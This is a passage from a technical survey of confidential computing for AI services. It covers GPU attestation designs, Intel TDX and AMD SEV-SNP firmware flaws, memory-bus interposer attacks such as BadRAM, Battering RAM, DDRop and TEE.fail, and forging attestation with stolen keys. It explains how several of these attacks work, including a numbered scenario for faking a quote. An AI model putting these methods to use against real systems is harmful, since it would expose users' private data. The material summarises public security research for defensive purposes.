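The newest design, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), proposes a format for a verifier to describe a TDX machine with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft Azure. Its authors work for Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The draft has no formal standing and expires on 22 November 2026.

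The draft says a client should release its secrets only if the verifier has established that every component is trustworthy and bound to the others. The verifier's result has a section for the TDX hardware, one for the software in the CVM and one for each GPU. It can also include a field called "ear_all_submods_bound", set to true, false or unknown. NVIDIA's section states the purpose of the GPU's report, so that an operator can't reuse a report made for routine maintenance.

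The field addresses the right question, but the draft makes it optional and doesn't specify how a verifier should determine its value. One verifier could report "true" after authenticating the session, and another after only comparing nonces.

The draft's sample result also shows that an overall verdict can hide problems in the components. It gives the whole system a positive status and marks the components as bound, but it lists the processor's security version as out of date and shows that the verifier found no reference values for some of the GPU's firmware. The sample is presumably an illustration rather than the record of a real check, because it combines a Hopper model name with measurements from Blackwell, the next generation. A client should still set its own rules for details such as outdated security versions and missing reference values.

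| | Meta | Intel Trust Authority | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the GPU | Measured code in the CVM | NVIDIA's service or a local verifier | NVIDIA's verifier, with another verifier combining the results |
| What connects the evidence | The CVM won't boot if the GPU fails | Both results are in one token | An optional field states whether the parts are bound |
| What the client sees of the GPU | Nothing directly | Versions and results for each GPU | Versions and results for each GPU |
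| Age of the GPU evidence | Since the last boot | Since the attestation request | Since evidence collection |

These designs could complement each other. Measured code could check the GPU over its own session, as in Meta's system, but also repeat the check with the client's nonce and add a digest of the GPU's report to the processor's report. The client could then inspect a current result.

### What can leak from a correct session

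Even if all four conditions hold, the channel may not protect everything that passes through it. Gu and colleagues tested one H100 with AMD SEV-SNP processors and found six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU. They reported the following problems to NVIDIA.

| Traffic | What a hostile host could do |
|---|---|
| Driver commands to the control processor | Read the unencrypted headers, and perhaps reorder, repeat or skip commands |
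| Memory transfers through the control processor | Estimate the size of large transfers from their timing |
| Reports of memory errors | See when a new error occurs |
| Management of memory shared by CVM and GPU | Read and alter queue data in the channel used for set-up |
| Erasure of GPU memory | Watch erasures and tamper with the signal that marks them complete |
| CUDA work, including weights, user data and GPU programs | Unknown |

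These are mostly leaks about activity. The researchers didn't recover prompts or weights, and the GPU still verifies the signed or encrypted contents of commands. For instance, a host that alters the queue data in the set-up channel could point the GPU to a false command, but the GPU should reject it because the signature would be wrong.

The last row is the most important for an AI service, but the researchers couldn't settle it because the software that handles CUDA work is closed source. They saw the software obtain the right kinds of keys, but could only reason about how it uses them. Users therefore have good reason to think that weights and prompts cross the link encrypted, but they rely on NVIDIA for the details.

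Gu and colleagues attribute the leaks to the software's age. Developers wrote much of it for hosts that customers trusted, and NVIDIA now has to find and update each exposed piece separately. The staging buffer makes this harder because someone has to decide which data must be encrypted before entering it.

### Locking a device with TDISP

Trusted I/O is a newer approach that removes the staging buffer and lets an approved device use the CVM's private memory directly. It needs support in both the processor and the device, and combines three protocols. SPDM authenticates the device. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts traffic on PCIe, the standard link between processors and devices. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) controls when a CVM may trust the device, and moves it through four states:

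1. Unlocked: the host can configure the device, and no CVM trusts it with private data.
2. Locked: the device freezes its security-relevant settings, such as the address ranges through which software reaches it. The CVM then examines the device's identity, measurements and configuration.
3. Running: the CVM has accepted the device, which may now handle private data.
4. Error: somebody has changed a locked setting or reset the device. The device stops its trusted traffic and must keep private data from leaking. It has to return to the unlocked state before a CVM can accept it again.

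Freezing the settings before the CVM examines them closes a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. If the CVM examined them first, the host could change them between the check and the first transfer.

On the processor's side, a trusted component checks the device's evidence and passes it to the CVM, which decides whether to accept the device. A memory controller for devices then limits the accepted device to its CVM's memory. On Intel machines, a marker on each PCIe message distinguishes trusted traffic from the rest.

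The IETF draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that the hardware stays the same after deployment. It requires the platform to block changes such as plugging in a new GPU, and leaves enforcement to the operator. TDISP could enforce this assumption, because a replacement device would start unlocked and the CVM would have to examine it before trusting it. But the protocol informs only the CVM, so the remote client would learn of the change only if the CVM closed the connection or sent new evidence.

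Intel and AMD have both specified processor support for TDISP, under the names TDX Connect and SEV-TIO, but GPU and Linux support was still incomplete in early 2026. Gu and colleagues report, citing the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs supported only encrypted transfers through staging buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, with more planned for later versions. NVIDIA's part of the IETF draft already mentions a TDISP mode, but the sample result is for a GPU that uses a staging buffer. Clients should check which mode a service reports and not assume that a new GPU uses TDISP.

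### Several GPUs and the links between them

Large models need several GPUs, and each GPU adds connections as well as a report. A CVM with eight GPUs produces nine reports, one for the CVM and one for each GPU. The CVM also has a separate session with each GPU, and there are 28 pairs of GPUs that may exchange data. A verifier can accept all nine reports without knowing anything about the connections between those pairs.

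NVIDIA's confidential mode for several Hopper H100 GPUs encrypts the PCIe link to the processor but, for the sake of speed, leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted. An attacker with access to the links or switches could read or alter intermediate results, and might be able to reconstruct a user's text from them. Meta acknowledges this risk but argues that NVLink's speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it make an attack harder. These practical obstacles don't give the kind of guarantee that encryption does.

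Blackwell adds NVLink encryption. In the scheme Gu and colleagues outline, each pair of GPUs shares keys. The sending GPU encrypts its data and places the ciphertext in a small unprotected part of its memory. The receiving GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Meta says it is still evaluating such hardware.

The IETF draft avoids the problem by assuming that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink. This keeps its guarantee simple but excludes many of the largest AI services. A trillion-parameter model with 2 terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs in one request.

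### When the client verifies only the front end

A service of that size runs on many machines, and the client usually connects to just one of them. In Meta's Private Processing, that machine runs the orchestrator, which passes work to other CVMs, called predictors, that run the models.

The client's policy accepts only evidence from the orchestrator and rejects any other type of CVM. The orchestrator then verifies each predictor with the same kind of attested connection that the client used. The predictor, in turn, checked its own GPU at boot. The client's conclusion about the GPU therefore rests on a chain:

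client → orchestrator → predictor → GPU

Each arrow represents a check, and the client performs only the first. It relies on the others because it knows the measurement of the orchestrator, whose code is supposed to refuse an unapproved predictor. The orchestrator relies on the predictor in the same way to check the GPU. As Meta describes it, the evidence that its CVMs exchange includes a processor report and proofs for the software, but no GPU report.

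The client has some influence over the second check. It sends the orchestrator the current time, the minimum firmware versions it accepts for AMD processors and the log keys it trusts. The orchestrator combines these with its own policy and applies the stricter requirement. If the client requires firmware version 12 and the orchestrator's policy requires 10, a predictor with version 11 fails. An outdated orchestrator policy therefore can't lower the client's standard. But the client doesn't receive the predictor's evidence, so it can't confirm that the orchestrator applied the rule.

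With this arrangement, a phone doesn't have to verify dozens of machines for each request, and Meta can replace a predictor without involving every client. But it also concentrates risk in the orchestrator. An attacker who takes over a running orchestrator can read users' messages there, even if the predictors are secure. A mistake in the code that checks predictors is a less obvious risk. If that code accepted a test version of a predictor, for example, an uncompromised orchestrator would send messages to it, and the client would still receive a valid report with the approved measurement.

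## Can the host's firmware undermine a virtual machine that has passed attestation?

A client that accepts an attestation report also relies on the hardware and firmware beneath the CVM, which enforce its isolation and produce the report. A flaw in these layers can let a host read a CVM even when it runs exactly the software the client approved. Researchers published three serious cases between October 2025 and April 2026, one on Intel processors and two on AMD processors.

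### What sits beneath the CVM

On Intel machines, the TDX module manages confidential virtual machines (CVMs) and prevents the host from accessing their memory. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.5 of the module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0. Two loaders verify and install the module. MCHECK, a closed-source routine that runs as part of a processor microcode update, checks that the host has configured the platform correctly.

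On AMD machines, the Secure Processor and a memory-ownership table called the reverse map table (RMP) handle much of this work. The RMP records which CVM owns each page of physical memory and at which address the CVM expects to find it. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) illustrates why encryption alone isn't enough. Suppose a CVM has one function that checks a password and another that always returns "success". On SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, a hypervisor could swap the encrypted pages containing these functions, so that every password check succeeded. With the RMP, the processor detects that the page is at the wrong address and blocks the access.

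Each 4-kilobyte page needs a 16-byte entry in the RMP, so a server with 4 terabytes of memory needs a table of about 16 gigabytes. That is too big to fit on the chip, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory.

Both kinds of server also run UEFI firmware from the motherboard maker or cloud provider. UEFI is the successor to BIOS. Intel and AMD treat it as untrusted, so their own components have to check what it has done.

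The launch measurement can't verify any of these layers, because an image produces the same measurement whether the platform is sound or flawed. The attestation report gives version numbers for the trusted firmware, but these don't show whether a release has an undiscovered flaw or whether the host interfered while the platform was starting.

### The review of TDX 1.5

Google's engineers examined the TDX module with Intel's help over five months in 2025, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. They had the source code and a server for testing attacks, and they used Google's Gemini model for some of the analysis. They focused on live migration and a feature for running virtual machines inside a confidential virtual machine, and looked only briefly at the loaders.

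The reviewers left out MCHECK because its source code wasn't available, and the helper program that supervises migrations because it wasn't ready. They also left out the software that signs attestation quotes, and side channels that reveal a confidential VM's memory access patterns.

The review found five vulnerabilities. The scores below use version 3.1 of CVSS, a common severity scale that runs from 0 to 10.

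| Vulnerability | Score | Cause | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | A race during migration | Full access to a CVM's memory |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | An arithmetic error in reading imported settings | Up to 8 kilobytes of the TDX module's own memory |
| CVE-2025-27572, CVE-2025-32467 and CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 each | The processor runs ahead of a check and reads past a boundary | Parts of the TDX module's own memory |

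The same advisory lists a sixth flaw, which Intel's own staff found and which could only interrupt service (Intel, 2026). Microsoft and Intel had already reviewed version 1.5, including live migration, and examined 29 possible lines of attack, but the most serious flaw was still in the production release when Google's engineers began their work.

### How a migration could expose a CVM

Live migration, which TDX supports, moves a running CVM to another server with only a brief pause. Cloud providers use it to replace hardware or install firmware without shutting down customers' virtual machines.

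1. A small helper CVM on each server checks the other server's evidence against a migration policy, and the two helpers exchange encryption keys.
2. The destination host creates an empty CVM. The TDX module there imports the settings that should never change, including flags that say whether the CVM may migrate and whether the host may debug it.
3. The CVM's memory follows in encrypted bundles while the original keeps running.
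4. The original stops, its processor state moves across, and the new copy takes over.

The CVM takes no part in this and doesn't know that it has moved.

CVE-2025-30513 was a time-of-check to time-of-use gap in step 2. The module checked each setting as it imported it, and rejected any migratable CVM with debugging turned on. But the import could pause, and during the pause the module accepted ordinary requests from the host to set up a new CVM in the same place. If such a request failed, the module didn't undo the changes it had already made. A hostile host could use a failed request to turn the debug flag on and then let the import resume, because the module didn't check the flag again.

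Debug mode exposed the CVM's memory and also let the host read the key to the migration bundles. The imported copy didn't work because it couldn't receive the original's virtual processors, but the attacker could still build another CVM from the decrypted contents, or take passwords and disk keys from them and use those against the original.

The attack was even simpler with only one server. The host could start migrating a CVM to the same machine, never finish the migration, and read the original CVM's memory while that CVM continued to serve users. Swidowski and colleagues demonstrated the key theft using a single host as both source and destination.

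Google researchers quoted by SecurityWeek point out that a migration can happen at any point in a CVM's life. In the working day described earlier, the host could have started one at 15:00, an hour after the verifier accepted the report. In the single-server version, the debug flag changes only on the unfinished copy. The original keeps its approved settings, so a new report from it should still show that debugging is off.

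Intel's fix adds a separate state for a CVM whose import has begun. In that state, the module rejects the ordinary set-up request. Intel supplied the fixed module to customers between September and December 2025 and published its advisory on 10 February 2026. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against its CVM customers.

| Processors | Affected TDX modules | Repaired from |
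|---|---|---|
| 4th and 5th generation Xeon, and Xeon 6 with E-cores | 1.5.20 and earlier | 1.5.24 or 1.5.25, depending on the platform |
| Xeon 6 with P-cores, and Xeon 6 SoC | 2.0.12 and earlier | 2.0.14 |

A verifier should now require the following:

- **A repaired module.** The report gives a security version number, which the verifier can compare with a minimum. After publishing the flaws, Intel planned to start a process called TCB Recovery, which makes an outdated platform's reduced security visible in attestation.
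- **Debugging and migration both turned off.** Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check the report for disabled migration until the repair is everywhere.
- **A strict policy if migration stays on.** The policy has to set minimum versions for the destination. Otherwise, the host could move the CVM from a repaired server to a vulnerable one.

A cautious verifier would also check which module version was running when the CVM was created. If the CVM started under a vulnerable module, the host could have copied its keys before installing the fix.

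### Corrupting AMD's memory table at start-up

The RMP protects itself because its entries also cover the memory that holds the table, but this works only once the table exists. While the Secure Processor is filling it in, other barriers have to keep the host out.

RMPocalypse exploits a gap between these barriers and the finished table's own checks. The relevant barrier was at the memory controller, but a processor core holds recent writes in a cache before sending them to memory. A write to the RMP could therefore stay in the cache until the Secure Processor had finished and lifted the barrier. The RMP's checks apply when a core makes a write, not when the cache later sends it to memory, so the old write went through unchecked. According to the researchers' project page, *RMPocalypse* (2025), a single 8-byte write was enough, because changing the right entry exposes the rest of the table.

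*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack on the RMP, this time through the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the cores, memory and devices in an AMD processor. UEFI firmware sets some of the network's routing rules at start-up and is supposed to lock them afterwards, but the Secure Processor didn't check that they were locked. The Secure Processor's writes to memory also followed the routing rules for devices before those for memory. A host with malicious UEFI firmware could therefore divert these writes while the Secure Processor was setting up the RMP. The set-up appeared to succeed, but the table still held whatever the hypervisor had put there.

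Both attacks happen before the CVM starts, and their effects last through its life. For each CVM, the Secure Processor stores the debug setting and the launch digest on a page in memory. It encrypts this page but doesn't check whether anyone has altered it, so only the RMP prevents the host from overwriting it. With the RMP corrupted, the host can defeat attestation in two ways:

- **It can turn debugging on after the client has checked the report.** The host can't see what it is changing on the encrypted page, but each attempt has a 50% chance of flipping the debug setting. In 1,006 tests of Fabricked, this took 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the CVM couldn't detect the failed attempts.
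- **It can start a malicious image and give it the digest of an approved one.** The Secure Processor then signs a report with a valid signature and a false measurement.

The report is accurate until the debug attack makes it out of date, but with the false digest it is wrong from the start. A client would see nothing suspicious in either case.

The table compares the two attacks. Its product lists come from Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, which relays AMD's bulletin on RMPocalypse, and from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*.

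| | RMPocalypse (CVE-2025-0033) | Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Hypervisor | Hypervisor and UEFI firmware |
| Processors tested | Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Zen 5 |
| Products AMD names | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | "Some Zen 5-based products" |
| Reported to AMD | 3 February 2025 | 3 August 2025 |
| Made public | 13 October 2025 | April 2026 |

Schlüter and colleagues could not test Fabricked on older processors because they had no suitable motherboard. AMD's description names only Zen 5, but its table of fixes also lists the EPYC 7003, a Zen 3 family, so owners of older servers should check for an update too.

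Neither attack requires physical access, but both require the host to control the moment when SEV-SNP starts. The Secure Processor will not start SEV-SNP if virtual machines are already running, so someone who broke into a hypervisor later would have to shut down the existing CVMs first. This doesn't constrain a dishonest operator, because the operator controls the server from the beginning and may supply its firmware.

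AMD acknowledged both flaws. In a statement relayed by the server maker MiTAC Computing, AMD said it had reproduced RMPocalypse and released mitigations. AMD attributes Fabricked to the missing check for the lock and directs customers to server makers for firmware updates.

AMD rated both flaws 5.9 on version 4.0 of the severity scale (The Hacker News, 2025, for RMPocalypse). Intel gave CVE-2025-30513 a score of 8.4 on the same version, although all three flaws let a host read a CVM's memory. The scores differ partly because AMD describes its flaws as a loss of integrity (protection against alteration). The researchers showed that this loss leads directly to a loss of confidentiality, so 5.9 seems too low. An operator that schedules repairs by score might install AMD's fixes later than it should.

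The repairs may not end the problem, because *BREAKFAST* (2026) describes a second attack that misroutes the Secure Processor's memory requests through the Infinity Fabric, and argues that the two belong to a wider class of attacks. Nobody outside Intel can easily tell whether TDX has a similar weakness. MCHECK is supposed to catch a misconfigured platform, but both Schlüter's group and Google's reviewers lacked the information to examine it.

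### Two sources for one version number

A client can require repaired firmware only if it can tell which version is running. In SEV-SNP, the firmware writes its version into the attestation report, and AMD's certificate for the signing key also states a version. The certificate is more reliable because old firmware can't derive a newer version's key.

The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing found that Meta's client took the firmware version from the attestation report instead of from the certificate for the key that signed it. Hess and colleagues rated this finding, TOB-WAPI-8, as high severity. Suppose version 8 of the firmware has a known flaw and version 12 fixes it (both numbers are invented). An attacker who has taken over version 8 can make it write "12" in the report, but the firmware can sign that report only with the key for version 8, and that key's certificate lists version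 8. Meta's client would have verified the signature, read "12" from the report, and accepted the server as up to date.

Trail of Bits notes that researchers had already shown how to extract encryption keys from older SEV-SNP firmware. Meta's client now checks the firmware version against the certificate and enforces minimum versions written into the WhatsApp app's source code. Raising a minimum therefore probably requires an app update, and users who postpone the update keep the old minimum.

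Firmware updates can also arrive while a CVM is running. TDX supports this through TD Preserving Updates, a feature introduced in version 1.5. On AMD, the verifier needs the certificate for the new version's key after an update. An update generally helps the client, but it can't recover data that has already leaked. New firmware alone also wouldn't repair an RMP that the host had corrupted at start-up, because the server has to restart to rebuild the table.

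Some repairs don't appear as a higher version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers a flaw that lets someone with physical access run code on the Secure Processor, and it lists a separate platform information bit that indicates the repair. A verifier that compares only version numbers would miss whether the repair is in place.

### What each remedy would have stopped

| Flaw | Minimum firmware version | Ban on migration | Ban on debugging | New attestation after a migration or update |
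|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | Yes, once a repair exists | Yes | No | Not reliably |
| The other four TDX flaws | Yes, once a repair exists | No | No | No |
| RMPocalypse and Fabricked | Yes, once a repair exists | No | No | No |
| TOB-WAPI-8 | Only if the client checks the certificate | No | No | No |

Requiring minimum firmware versions has the widest effect, and it works even against RMPocalypse and Fabricked, which can forge the launch digest. Neither attack takes over the Secure Processor's firmware, so the host can't make an old version sign with a newer version's key. A verifier that requires the repaired version and checks the certificate will reject a server running an older one, even if the launch digest matches the expected value.

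A ban on migration would have stopped CVE-2025-30513 before anyone knew about it, because the attack works only on a CVM that its owner has made migratable. It wouldn't have stopped CVE-2025-32007, which is also in the migration code, because that attacker imports its own CVM to read the module's memory, regardless of the victim's settings. Under a ban, the provider has to shut the CVM down for maintenance. An AI service that keeps no lasting data in its CVMs can probably accept this, since it can start a replacement elsewhere. The service would also avoid relying on the migration helper, which Google's reviewers didn't examine.

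A ban on debugging is necessary because the host could otherwise launch the CVM in debug mode. The audit of Private Processing included an informational finding that Meta's client didn't enforce all such protections available in SEV-SNP's launch policy. But enforcing the ban wouldn't have stopped any of the flaws in the table. In three of them, CVE-2025-30513, RMPocalypse and Fabricked, the host could turn debugging on after the CVM had started with it off.

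Repeating attestation after an honest migration is useful because it shows whether the new server has older firmware, but it is much weaker against a hostile host. A TDX CVM can't tell the client that it has moved, so the client would have to request attestation at regular intervals. With RMPocalypse or Fabricked, the host can also prepare for the check, because the CVM's request for a report passes through the hypervisor, which can restore the original debug setting before forwarding the request. With TOB-WAPI-8, compromised firmware would repeat the false version number.

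Customers can't set a minimum version to require a repair they don't know about. About eight months passed between the first report of RMPocalypse and AMD's bulletin, and the gap was roughly as long for Fabricked. Intel began supplying its repaired module in September 2025, up to five months before the flaw became public. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to install repairs before a flaw becomes public, but are also the suspected attackers in confidential computing. A dishonest provider given advance notice could have months to exploit a flaw while its customers' verifiers still accepted the old version. The researchers told only AMD about Fabricked and left it to coordinate with everyone else.

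## Can hardware be altered after it passes its start-up checks?

Someone who controls a server's software and can also open the machine can interfere with the memory bus, the wires between the processor and the memory modules. Between December 2024 and September 2026, overlapping groups of researchers published three such attacks, called BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop. Each later attack worked where a new check or a newer type of memory had stopped the previous one.

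### BadRAM and the check at boot

When a server starts, the processor reads each memory module's size from a small chip on the module. The BadRAM researchers rewrote this chip to double the module's apparent size, SecurityWeek reported. The processor then used addresses beyond the real memory. Each was an alias, a second address for a location that already had an ordinary one. The equipment cost less than $10, according to *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' project page.

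The processor's access rules apply to addresses, so an alias gets around them. On AMD machines, the reverse map table (RMP) guards a CVM's page at its ordinary address but not at the alias. AMD also left the RMP unencrypted, so an attacker could edit it through an alias. The BadRAM attack faked attestation reports and inserted backdoors into CVMs.

Some BadRAM attacks don't require physical access to the server. If the manufacturer left the memory module's configuration chip unlocked, software with administrator rights on the host can rewrite it.

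In December 2024, AMD announced firmware repairs for third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors in *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*. Trusted firmware now checks for aliases at boot, and AMD defines a bit in the attestation report as meaning that the check has completed since the last reset and that there are no aliases. Intel already had such a check for TDX and for the server version of SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of virtual machines. The BadRAM attack didn't work on either.

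### Battering RAM waits until the check is over

Battering RAM (2025) uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The researchers built one for about $50. During boot it passes every signal through unchanged, so the firmware finds no aliases. The attacker later switches it on to redirect some memory accesses to a different location. According to the abstract of TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk on this work, the method defeats the firmware defences that vendors introduced after BadRAM.

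This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap in the hardware. In the working day described earlier, the firmware would have checked for aliases before 09:00, and the attacker could have switched on the interposer at 15:00. A report requested at 15:01 would still carry AMD's bit, because the check completed and found no aliases. The server would have to either check its memory continuously to notice the change or use encryption that makes the change harmless.

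Battering RAM works only on DDR4, the memory in older servers. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that DDR5, which today's cloud servers use, sends commands in a different format that blocks Battering RAM's redirection.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to alter DDR5 memory. An interposer board makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it, so the old data stays in place. The parts cost $159, and someone can install the board in minutes. A search for aliases would find nothing, no matter when it ran, because every address still leads to the right location.

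### Why the processor accepts old data

All three attacks exploit the lack of memory freshness, the guarantee that the processor reads the latest value written to an address. (This is separate from the freshness of an attestation report.) The affected systems always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same ciphertext.

Suppose the processor encrypts any number stored at one address by adding the secret value 37. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) first stores 10 there, which means administrators may log in, and memory holds 47. The CVM later stores 25, which means they may not, and memory holds 62. An attacker who saved the 47 then writes it back to the same address. The processor decrypts it to 10, and the CVM lets administrators log in.

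The attacker doesn't need to know the secret number, 37. BadRAM and Battering RAM let the attacker restore the old value, 47, while DDRop stops the new value, 62, from replacing it.

An integrity tag is a short code that the processor computes from the data with a secret key. It would let the processor detect an invented ciphertext, but the attacker can save an old ciphertext with its tag and restore both later. To detect that, the processor also needs a record of which version is current, stored where the attacker can't alter it.

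| Memory protection | Attacker inserts an invented value | Attacker restores an old value |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption only | The processor reads nonsense | The processor reads the old value |
| Encryption and an integrity tag | The processor detects it | The processor reads the old value |
| Encryption, a tag and freshness | The processor detects it | The processor detects it |

AMD promises that a confidential virtual machine will read back the data it last wrote. This promise holds only against software on the host, because the Reverse Map Table does not control the memory bus.

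### What the attackers gained

How a system uses its encryption keys affects what an attacker can do with old ciphertext. Server SGX uses one key for all protected programs, so an attacker's program can read ciphertext saved from a victim's program. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, Battering RAM could read and write any SGX-protected memory in plaintext. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each CVM its own key, but Battering RAM could still falsify attestation. The launch digest is stored on an encrypted page, so an attacker who can restore old ciphertext can give a malicious CVM the digest of an approved one.

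DDRop's most serious results are on Intel TDX. The TDX module keeps page tables that determine which physical memory each CVM can reach, and it clears a new table by writing empty entries. If DDRop discards those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory beforehand. The attacker's own CVM can then reach any physical address in the server, and the researchers used this access in two ways:

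- **They switched a victim's CVM into debug mode.** Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, as with Fabricked. The host then copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original settings, so a later attestation report would look normal.
- **They changed the launch measurement of a CVM they controlled.** The TDX module then signed a report saying that this CVM had started with approved software.

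SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited.

### Stealing keys by watching

WireTap and TEE.fail, both from 2025, also use interposers, but to record the data on the bus rather than change it. An observer can learn a lot from these recordings when the encryption is fixed. In the example above, anyone who knows that 47 once meant "administrators may log in" will know it means the same thing the next time it appears at that address.

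Intel describes WireTap as building a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to readable values. This works for data with few possible values. A signing key has far too many, but software that signs a message may process the key a few bits at a time, and each piece has only a few possible values. The attacker can reconstruct the key by watching these pieces.

Observing the memory bus used to be expensive. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) demonstrated MemBuster, an attack on an older version of SGX, with equipment that the BadRAM researchers put at about $170,000. WireTap's set-up cost about $1,000.

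TEE.fail, from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extended this kind of attack to DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reports that it extracts cryptographic keys from systems protected by TDX and SEV-SNP. It also worked on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These can hide ciphertext from software on the host, but an interposer reads it directly from the wires. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes three minutes.

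| Attack | Year | Method | Memory | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | Creates aliases from boot | DDR4 and DDR5 | SEV-SNP on third- and fourth-generation EPYC, and partly the old desktop SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Creates aliases after boot | DDR4 | SEV-SNP and server SGX |
| WireTap | 2025 | Observes | DDR4 | Server SGX |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Observes | DDR5 | TDX, SEV-SNP (including Zen 5) and server SGX |
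| DDRop | 2026 | Discards writes | DDR5 | TDX, server SGX and, to a lesser extent, SEV-SNP |

### What a stolen attestation key can sign

Altering memory affects the server that holds the interposer, but a stolen attestation key is more dangerous because the attacker can use it anywhere. On Intel machines, the software that signs attestation quotes is an SGX program, so its key passes through the server's memory. AMD's Secure Processor signs its own reports, which should make its key harder to steal from the memory bus.

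Suppose an attacker buys a genuine Intel server and extracts its attestation key. The attacker can then deceive a client as follows.

1. The attacker runs an inference server on an ordinary computer with no TEE, and records every prompt.
2. A client connects and sends a nonce.
3. The attacker writes a quote containing the nonce, the approved measurements, a current firmware version and a hash of the attacker's own connection key.
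4. The attacker signs the quote with the stolen key.
5. The verifier follows the key's certificate back to Intel, finds every value in order and accepts the quote.
6. The client encrypts its data to the attacker's key.

Every check described so far depends on the signature coming from genuine hardware. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because an attacker with a stolen key can sign a new quote for each request. Requiring a higher minimum firmware version doesn't help either, as long as the stolen key's certificate meets it. The verifier could detect the fraud only if Intel had revoked the certificate, or if the verifier had other grounds for rejecting that particular processor.

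The same theft undermines GPU evidence, even though the GPU's own signing key stays secret. The earlier conditions for a sound composite require measured code in the CVM to check the GPU and hold the keys to its session. With a false processor quote, the attacker can claim that this code is running when it isn't. The attacker could obtain a valid report from a genuine GPU, put its digest in the false quote and run the model on a different GPU with no protection. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail found that stolen attestation keys let attackers defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without any TEE protection.

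Schneier on Security says that TEE.fail defeats the protections of all three chipmakers. For NVIDIA, this is true of the system as a whole, but the weakness is in the CPU's evidence. A client that received only the GPU's report could still correctly conclude that a genuine GPU had signed it, but wouldn't know whether that GPU was handling its data.

### The dispute over physical attacks

The chipmakers say these attacks are outside the protection they offer. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), published the day Battering RAM became public, says AMD plans no mitigation because the attack falls outside its published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on TEE.fail. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered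 or replayed data. It notes that it said this in 2021, and it didn't assign vulnerability numbers to WireTap or Battering RAM. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider. A provider's technicians can reach its servers, someone can tamper with a module during delivery, and a government can compel access. An attacker needs only one short visit to install the interposer and can do everything else through software. KU Leuven (2025) also mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance, and says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

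The researchers also have a point about how people describe the technology. Wilke (2025), who helped discover BadRAM, writes in his doctoral thesis that access restrictions stop software attacks on TEEs and that memory encryption prevents physical ones. A customer who reads only a description like this could easily miss the exclusion in AMD's technical paper.

AMD has not applied the exclusion strictly. It fixed BadRAM, which some attackers could carry out without physical access. In August 2026, it also published fixes for the Secure Processor flaw mentioned earlier, even though exploiting that flaw requires physical access and AMD said the attack was outside its threat model. AMD's decisions may depend partly on what it can fix, since firmware could repair both of these flaws but can't add freshness to a memory system that lacks it.

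### Who owns the machine?

Whether the exclusion is reasonable depends on who owns the server and what the client suspects them of. For example, a hospital that rents a CVM from a large cloud provider might mainly fear other customers, outside intruders and dishonest administrators. The provider controls access to the building and can deny control of the hypervisor to the people who handle servers. An attacker would then need both physical access and control of the hypervisor, or an accomplice. The hospital can reasonably accept the exclusion if it is willing to trust the provider's physical security, but not if it fears that a government will compel the provider to cooperate.

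An outside inspector is in a very different position, such as a regulator checking that an AI company is running the model it declared on its own servers. The company controls the building, employs the technicians, and can take as long as it likes over an attack. It may also have a strong reason to deceive the regulator. For such an owner, $159 or even $170,000 is a trivial expense. A threat model that excludes physical attacks by the owner therefore leaves out the attacker the regulator has most reason to suspect.

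WhatsApp users are closer to the inspector's position than to the hospital's, because Meta runs the service and owns the servers, and the auditors of Private Processing treated Meta's staff as possible attackers.

### Integrity, freshness and their cost

Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode, which adds integrity tags to encrypted memory, as extra protection against attacks that use aliases. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with P-cores. It would also stop DDRop from switching a victim's CVM into debug mode, an attack that worked only in TDX's default mode.

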